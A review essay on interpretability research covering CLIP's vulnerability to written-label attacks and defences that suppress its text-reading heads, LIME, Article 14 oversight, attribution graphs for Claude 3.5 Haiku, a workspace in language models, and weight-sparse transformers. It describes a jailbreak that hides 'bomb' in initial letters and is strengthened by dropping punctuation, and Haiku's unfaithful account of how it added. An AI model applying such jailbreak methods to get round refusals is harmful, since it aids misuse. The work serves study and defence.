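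The researchers did not need to understand the whole model to predict what a written label would do. In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that announced the work, they say that studying single neurons can't fully document the model's behaviour. For example, they did not know how CLIP recognised San Francisco. It could often tell that their own photographs came from the city, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron, and the recognition did not seem to break down into simpler ideas such as "California" and "city".

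The finding also helps predict the effect of labels that nobody has tried. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron for positive feelings that responds to "Thank You", "Merci" and "Danke", but they found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. We can therefore expect a French label to be more likely to mislead CLIP than an Arabic one.

Kästner and Crook's main case study is partial too. Chris Olah's team traced a circuit that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1. The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 weights. To check their explanation, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it responded to pictures much as the original did. This is strong evidence about how the network detects curves, but InceptionV1 also recognises dogs, cars and hundreds of other things. Kästner and Crook accept that researchers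 don't have to explain every weight, and they say no general rule can specify how much mechanistic understanding is enough. This makes their holism look more like a goal for a research programme than a condition that each useful explanation must meet.

Their argument is stronger when the aim is to rule out danger. Studying the neurons revealed one weakness but could not show that there were no others. An airport could guard against written labels and still have a scanner that failed on an unrelated kind of picture. Showing that a system is safe in general takes something much closer to a holistic explanation than showing that written labels no longer fool it.

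### Switching off the heads that read

Goh's attacks changed only the pictures, not the network, so they didn't establish which components let a written word affect CLIP's answer. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dyslexify*, using five newer CLIP models that process images with a transformer. These models divide a picture into patches and collect information from them in an extra token, the class token, which represents the whole picture. Using simple classifiers trained on this token, they found that information about the object builds up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network.

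Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each attention head's attention went to patches containing text. Starting with the heads that attended most to text, they cut off each head's contribution to the class token and kept the cut if it helped with labelled pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads. They also varied how much these heads attended to the picture. The more the heads attended to it, the more effective the attacks were.

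In one of the larger models, written labels reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories from about 83% to 47%. Cutting off the reading heads raised accuracy on the labelled pictures to 69% and left accuracy on unlabelled pictures almost unchanged. These heads account for much of the drop, but the remaining gap of about 14 points must have other causes.

Kästner and Crook wrote that CLIP was luckily not used in high-stakes settings. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based model that other researchers had built to diagnose skin lesions, and found that written words lowered its accuracy by up to 22%. Their defence raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%, but they had to reselect the heads using pictures of skin. Despite this defence, written words can still reach some chatbots that accept pictures, because these chatbots use the patches as well as the class token.

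In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the reading heads without using labelled examples. They trained a separate sparse dictionary for each head to break its activity into features, then compared the pictures that activate each feature. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for a written word may share only similar lettering. Heads with many features for written words are probably reading heads. A separate score, based on which image patches strengthen each feature, tended to identify the same heads.

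On one set of photographs of labelled objects, suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for Hufe's method. Suppressing them also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 81.5% to 80.5%. Suppressing a head only when it was unusually active reduced that loss to about 0.2 points, but raised accuracy on the labelled objects only to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues left heads with middling scores unclassified, so they don't claim that every head either reads text or recognises objects.

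The results across these models suggest that findings about one model can partly generalise to others. Kästner and Crook expect some insights to carry over between systems, partly because systems that do a complex task efficiently should work in similar ways. The weakness that Goh's team found also appeared in models with a different architecture, but the particular neurons did not, and both later teams had to search each model for its own reading heads.

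### How LIME explains one answer

LIME is a leading example of the methods that Kästner and Crook consider insufficient. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and the name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It can explain a single answer from any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier and see its outputs. For the apple with the note, it works as follows:

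1. Divide the picture into regions, such as the apple and the note.
2. Make many copies with different regions greyed out.
3. Run CLIP on every copy and record the probability of "iPod".
4. Give more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula with one weight for each region, and report the regions with the largest weights.

With invented probabilities, two regions and equal importance for every copy, the best formula is 0.91 × note + 0.03 × apple, where each word stands for 1 if that region is visible and 0 if it is grey:

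| Visible regions | Probability of "iPod" | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and note | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Note only | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Apple only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The formula is never wrong by more than 0.01, and it correctly shows that the note matters far more than the apple. But a second model that cannot read and classifies any white rectangle as a gadget could produce the same four probabilities, and LIME would then give the same explanation for both. This is why Kästner and Crook say that highlighting the label doesn't explain CLIP's reliance on it.

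A user could tell the two models apart without looking inside either, by replacing the note with a blank one or writing "pizza" on it. The search through category names used the same kind of experiment. Such experiments are an alternative to both a single LIME explanation and a holistic one. Looking inside was most useful for finding texts such as "$$$", which few people would think to try.

### Idealization or deception

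Kästner and Crook quote a more basic objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". She also argues that an explanation that agreed completely with an opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly.

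Will Fleisher defends methods like LIME as idealized models of the network they explain. LIME's formula works differently from CLIP, but like the ideal gas model, it could be a felicitous falsehood, an inaccuracy that aids understanding.

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but she doesn't think calling something an idealization is enough. In a 2024 paper, she proposes a framework for deciding whether a method's distortions belong to a successful idealization or deceive the people who rely on them. She finds that leading methods for ranking features, and methods that suggest changes to the input, are prone to fail as idealizations.

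An apple with two notes shows why a test like hers is necessary. Suppose both notes read "iPod", and CLIP gives that label a probability of 0.95 if at least one note is visible and 0.02 if neither is. LIME's formula adds up the contributions of the regions, so it can't represent the fact that either note is enough. If all combinations count equally, the best formula is about 0.25 plus 0.47 for each visible note. It correctly identifies the notes as what matters, but predicts that removing one will lower the probability to 0.72, when it would actually stay at 0.95. This error doesn't matter if someone only wants to know what CLIP is responding to, but it would mislead them about whether removing one note will solve the problem.

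That prediction would be corrected if nearly all the importance went to copies of the image with only one region hidden. But both notes would then get a weight close to zero, because hiding either one alone changes nothing, and a user could conclude that neither matters. The attack on the chihuahua image, which used eight copies of the word "pizza", could cause the same problem. Fleisher's defence therefore succeeds for some uses of LIME, but a user needs to know where adding up the regions' weights goes wrong before relying on the result.

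### From the model to the world

We may learn little about the things a network classifies from even a faithful explanation of the network. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. This inference requires the network to predict the phenomenon reliably and the explanation to describe the network faithfully. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness could leave the conclusions unjustified, because neither shows that the network reaches its answers the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

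Oh and Jin accept that the explanation can suggest how the phenomenon might work, provided the suggestion fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. Otherwise nobody could tell a real clue from a quirk of the training data. They reject the stronger reading, that the explanation reveals how the phenomenon actually works, unless evidence from outside the network supports it.

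Their argument applies to circuits as well as LIME, since a circuit adds detail only about the network. This limits one benefit Kästner and Crook hope for, that mechanistic explanations of networks will help scientists understand the world. A complete account of the skin-lesion model would not by itself show what makes a lesion malignant.

OpenAI came close to an inference of this kind when it said that CLIP's neurons give a clue to a mechanism that natural and artificial vision may share. Unlike the models Oh and Jin discuss, CLIP did not learn from recordings of brains. But the Halle Berry neuron is the sort of outside evidence they ask for, and it makes the idea worth investigating, though it does not establish it. Their objection does not affect anyone who only wants a faithful explanation of CLIP itself.

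### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

European law also calls for an understanding of the system itself. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or law enforcement. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", monitor the system for unexpected performance, and intervene.

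These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Kästner and Crook think that meeting the demands for understanding and intervention crucially requires a detailed understanding of a system's functional organisation. The wording of these demands supports a more modest standard. The demand for understanding covers capacities and limitations, not how they arise, and applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Intervening can mean pressing a stop button, which requires no knowledge of circuits.

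Understanding a limitation "properly" still has to mean more than having heard a warning about it. Suppose someone tells an airport overseer only that writing on a bag can confuse the scanner. Like the boy in the fire chief example, she knows a true cause but can't say whether a brand name, a row of dollar signs or a word in Arabic would have the same effect. If she can answer such questions and knows when to search a bag by hand, she can reasonably claim to understand the limitation properly, even if she doesn't know which neurons produce it. Whoever trains her has to learn the answers first, either by studying the inside of the scanner or by running many tests.

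## Tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

CLIP's task is narrow compared with that of a chatbot, which has to continue almost any text a user types. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on how much of a chatbot's computation researchers can follow from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for producing an attribution graph, which shows how the words of one prompt lead, through a series of features, to one token of the model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

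### A readable substitute for the model

Many of the units in a transformer's layers take part in several unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the units' output using many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of the numbers at its layer exceeds a threshold. It then contributes to the transcoder's estimates of what the units produce in that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the estimate is:

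estimate₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations in the first layer, and W₁₃ holds the weights that map them to the third layer. Training brings the estimates closer to the units' real outputs and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

Putting the transcoder in place of the units gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small research model with 18 layers, using prompts where the original predicted the correct next token with a probability below 80%. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

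To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the real output, and they fix the attention patterns to those Haiku produced on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly Haiku's answer. This doesn't show that it reaches the answer in the same way, since the error terms would force the answers to match even if the features were badly wrong.

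With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature add up. Each influence is an earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, so its influence is 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and the error terms add 0.5, the total is 4. Removing "Texas" would halve that total. One eighth of it comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

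Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so an algorithm removes the parts of the graph that influence the answer least. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several versions of the graph. The completeness score reflects how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
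|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered there. Finally, they test the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in Haiku itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

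Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it both draws on a similar sentence it has memorised and works in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

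When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps, all to places that are not US states, worked only with a stronger intervention.

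Some of these results are better evidence than others. The intervention holds activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, so some agreement with the graph before that layer is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes an intervention more likely to succeed.

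### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 comes from two sets of features working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other computes the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Some of these features work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them because a feature that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Such a feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both high enough to activate the feature, at least one of the others must be too. An intermediate feature such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9"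 avoids this problem.

Interventions mostly supported the account. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit, and left the estimate of size mostly intact. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Someone who understood the graph could have predicted the first result but would have been off by one on the second.

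The clock from modular addition partly carries over to Haiku, so it would have given a researcher a useful place to start looking but an incomplete explanation. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This is consistent with a clock that makes a separate calculation for each modulus. But some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

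Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with one route for the size of the sum and another for its last digit. Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add, so it predicts the right answers, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. For the same reason, an AI agent's account of its actions may be poor evidence of what led to them.

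The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku predicts that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The finding therefore held on a very different task within the same model. The graph for 36 + 59 could not have shown this alone. The researchers noticed it by looking at other texts in which the feature was active.

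### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the examples existence proofs because each shows that a mechanism operates in at least one context.

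Error terms account for some of what is missing. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The effect on a graph can be larger, because an error term has no inputs and any path traced back to one stops there. In an example graph made with a 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. In one extreme case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out why Haiku refused.

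Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also do not explain why the model attends to particular words. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly connects this answer with the earlier "Sally", but does not show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

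Holding attention fixed is an idealization in Elgin's sense. It is reasonable for the Dallas example, where the features are mostly what is of interest. For the "Aunt Sally" example, it leaves out what needs explaining, just as the ideal gas model leaves out the attraction between molecules that cools carbon dioxide as it passes through a valve. The output is right in both cases, so a user can't tell from it that the idealization has failed.

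A graph also shows only active features, though inactive features can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, it does so partly because these features stayed off. Researchers can add these features to a graph, but only if they already suspect that the features matter.

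Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They used the graph to estimate the influence of one feature on another, then measured the effect of removing the first feature. The rankings by estimated influence and by measured effect had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the model and in its corrected copy. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short stretches of a computation than for the whole.

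Such differences arise partly because a cross-layer transcoder can merge repeated steps. In a prompt about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers, but the transcoder represents all the Copenhagen features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but omits the interaction. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. They warned that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

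In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free software library that lets other researchers make attribution graphs for models with public weights. More people can now check the method, but different reasonable analyses may still produce different explanations, as with the XOR networks.

### What a graph for one prompt explains

The Dallas graph gives understanding-why. Someone who grasps it can name intermediate steps and say what should happen if one of them changes. Her understanding is partial and covers only why Haiku gave one answer to one prompt.

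It is hard to go from there to a general account of how Haiku recalls capitals, because the same task may involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found only features that were active on some. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger. Two graphs might therefore show the same mechanism even if they have no features in common.

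A partial explanation can nevertheless support a new prediction. In one experiment, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The graph connected the refusal with features for the start of a new sentence. This suggested that telling Haiku to leave out punctuation would delay the refusal, and the instruction did make the trick somewhat more effective. This is wieldability in Elgin's sense. The explanation was still partial because the main mechanism of the refusal seemed to depend on attention patterns that the graph leaves out.

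Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features across all prompts, which would come closer to understanding the whole system. But features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. These weights are real but have no effect in normal use, so a complete diagram of the connections would be full of misleading ones. When the researchers restricted the analysis to addition, covering all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense. Even then, they mislabeled some features at first. They thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could check it on every sum. Researchers can't check a feature for something like refusing a request against every possible case.

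This limits what the method can contribute to safety. Lindsey and colleagues think it might sometimes reveal dangerous reasoning, but that failing to find any would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### A shared workspace

Tracing more prompts would produce more graphs without necessarily showing how the model is organised. Gurnee and colleagues address its organisation directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where they argue that language models have something that functions like a workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference between information inside and outside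 the workspace with a person who can describe her plan to go shopping but mostly can't describe the adjustments that keep her upright. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the model's activations would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

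J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token)

Here h is the list of numbers at a given layer and token, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies the current activations by J, then applies the step that normally turns the final layer into words. The result is a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model output. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model could put into words in some context, even if it won't in this one. The lens doesn't use a replacement model, so it has no error terms, but it also doesn't show how one feature connects to the next.

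Only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these active directions make up. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one in the Dallas example. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same category. The intended new answer ranked first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. This is better evidence of a general pattern than a few chosen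 examples, though the swap failed in a large minority of cases.

Another experiment suggests that intermediate concepts affect the model's answer mainly through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's representation without using the lens and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part was much smaller, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers also prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space, swapping it worked on only 6%.

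A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may fail to find them in it. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a low success rate may be due to the lens as much as to the model.

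The most informative results concern tasks that do not depend on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. With much of the J-space suppressed, it could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

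The analyses of the 6502 chip largely failed to recover this sort of fact. Someone who learns that a processor has registers, which many different instructions read and write, understands a good deal about how it is organised without tracing any one program. The workspace claim similarly helps researchers decide where to look in a language model. Much remains to be explained, since most of the activity lies outside the J-space and is described mainly as automatic.

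Gurnee and colleagues admit that it is not always obvious in advance which tasks will depend on the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on it. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. To predict how the model will handle a new task, a person needs another way to recognise whether the task is automatic.

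Outside scrutiny had only begun when the paper appeared. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the paper was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. This is useful evidence that the tool works on another model, but the claim about organisation needs a much larger test.

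A model may be using a concept even when the lens doesn't show it, and anyone using the lens to monitor a model would have to allow for this. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages whose lines were all roughly the same length, and it broke its own lines in about the right place. It must have used the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the numbers there had no effect. When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

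## Transformers trained with few connections

In the cases so far, researchers have had to explain networks that were already trained. The AI Safety Camp team that proposed the two standards for understanding an agent wanted people to build systems that are readable from the start. In the design it described, each module has a specific function, so a researcher can trace an output back to the module that computed it and check the intermediate results. The system also computes in a form that people can read, such as a graph. The team did not want to rely on a second AI system to translate, because its translation might not match what the first system was doing.

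The team also wanted predictions before each increase in scale. Researchers would start with a small system they definitely understand, then predict what a slightly larger one will learn and how quickly, given its training data, objective and training time. If the prediction failed, they would return to the theory before going further. This is harder than explaining a finished network, because nobody can adjust the explanation to fit the result. Even the work on modular addition would only partly meet this standard, since researchers can predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use but not which ones.

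To make a language model more readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Training still determines what each part does, since the researchers did not assign functions to modules, but a person has far fewer connections to follow.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit depends slightly on almost all of its inputs, and one concept can spread over many units. Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −1.2 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes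 it large enough. The number of weights kept falls gradually over about the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand ends up nonzero.

The models have one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store the same information.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes the model needs for a task and freezes the rest at their average activation over the training text, so that they no longer respond to the input. A node is a unit, one of the numbers an attention head uses, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm looks for the smallest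 circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of 86% every time.

### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer, two units respond to the opening quotation mark. The quote detector is positive for either kind of mark, while the quote classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last token, where the model has to close the string. A positive value there favours a double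 mark and a negative value favours a single one.

As an invented example, suppose the query is 4, and the key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at twenty other tokens. If each key has 16 numbers and only this one matters, the opening mark has a weight of exp(4 × 8/√16) = exp(8), or about 2,981, and each of the other tokens has a weight of exp(0) = 1. The opening mark gets 2,981/3,001 of the attention, or 99%. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 everywhere else, the head passes on 0.99 or −0.99.

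Calling the query constant is a simplification. Gao's team found that fixing the query at one value across all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The simplification therefore loses about 18% of what the query contributes, mostly on text unrelated to this task.

The circuit diagram is complete for closing strings, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others may matter for other kinds of text. Someone who has followed the circuit can explain why the model writes a double quotation mark, so she has understanding-why, but she still knows very little about the model as a whole. Gao's team is optimistic that people could trace this circuit without choosing a task first, but less optimistic about a bracket-counting circuit, whose components have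 about 1,500 connections.

### Fooling the model with a long list

The bracket circuit is a more interesting test of understanding because it led to predictions about new inputs. The task is to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

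Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes two brackets. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so it closes one. But if the nested list continues for 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the model should mistake the list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one.

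Gao and colleagues found that both tricks worked. The long list caused mistakes in the pruned circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability. This is a good example of wielding an understanding. It is also a modest case of transfer, since studying a sparse model helped the researchers predict a mistake in a dense one. The result doesn't establish that dense models count brackets by the same steps, because a different method could also fail on long lists.

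### What the smaller circuits cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the models depend on them. However, the researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

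If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. But the team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are too scattered to form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao's team expects some improvement but doubts that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

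In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the expense "a terrible cost". He accepts the drawback of having to train new models because the circuits are so clean. That seems reasonable for a research tool, but no company could build a competitive chatbot this way.

The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, and added "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In part of the training, one model took over from the other partway through a computation. The researchers then input a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote classifier to the value for a single mark, and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became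 much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to a signal for ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the bridges can link some of the same information in both models, but two examples are not enough to show that the models use it in the same way.

Finding sparse circuits may not require training a new model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the ordinary units of dense language models are as sparse a basis as the features that sparse autoencoders find, and they trace circuits directly through those units.

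### Whether the pruned circuits match the model

A small circuit is useful as an explanation only if the complete model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. He then ran the pruning algorithm on an absurd task. The circuit had to produce "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with a woman's name. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

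There was no reason for the model to learn the absurd rule. The algorithm's choice of which nodes to delete can apparently produce behaviour that the complete model does not have.

In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. All of these can be completed correctly either by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer, but the full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it must mostly have used the first. Of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many produced a circuit that relied on the second rule. These circuits had behavioural faithfulness on the sentences used for pruning, but not explanatory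 faithfulness.

Drori set the deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this produced smaller circuits, though he thinks averages might have produced more faithful ones. He attributes the lack of faithfulness to the pruning, not the sparse training. A commenter on his post suggests letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off. A circuit would pass only if it kept working whatever the adversary chose, so it could not depend on a convenient set of deletions.

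The string circuit is better supported than most pruned circuits because Gao and colleagues also intervened on its nodes to check their descriptions of them. But they admit that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start with a single weight instead of a task and don't use pruning. They set the weight to zero and find where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao's model, the rule is that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those words recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

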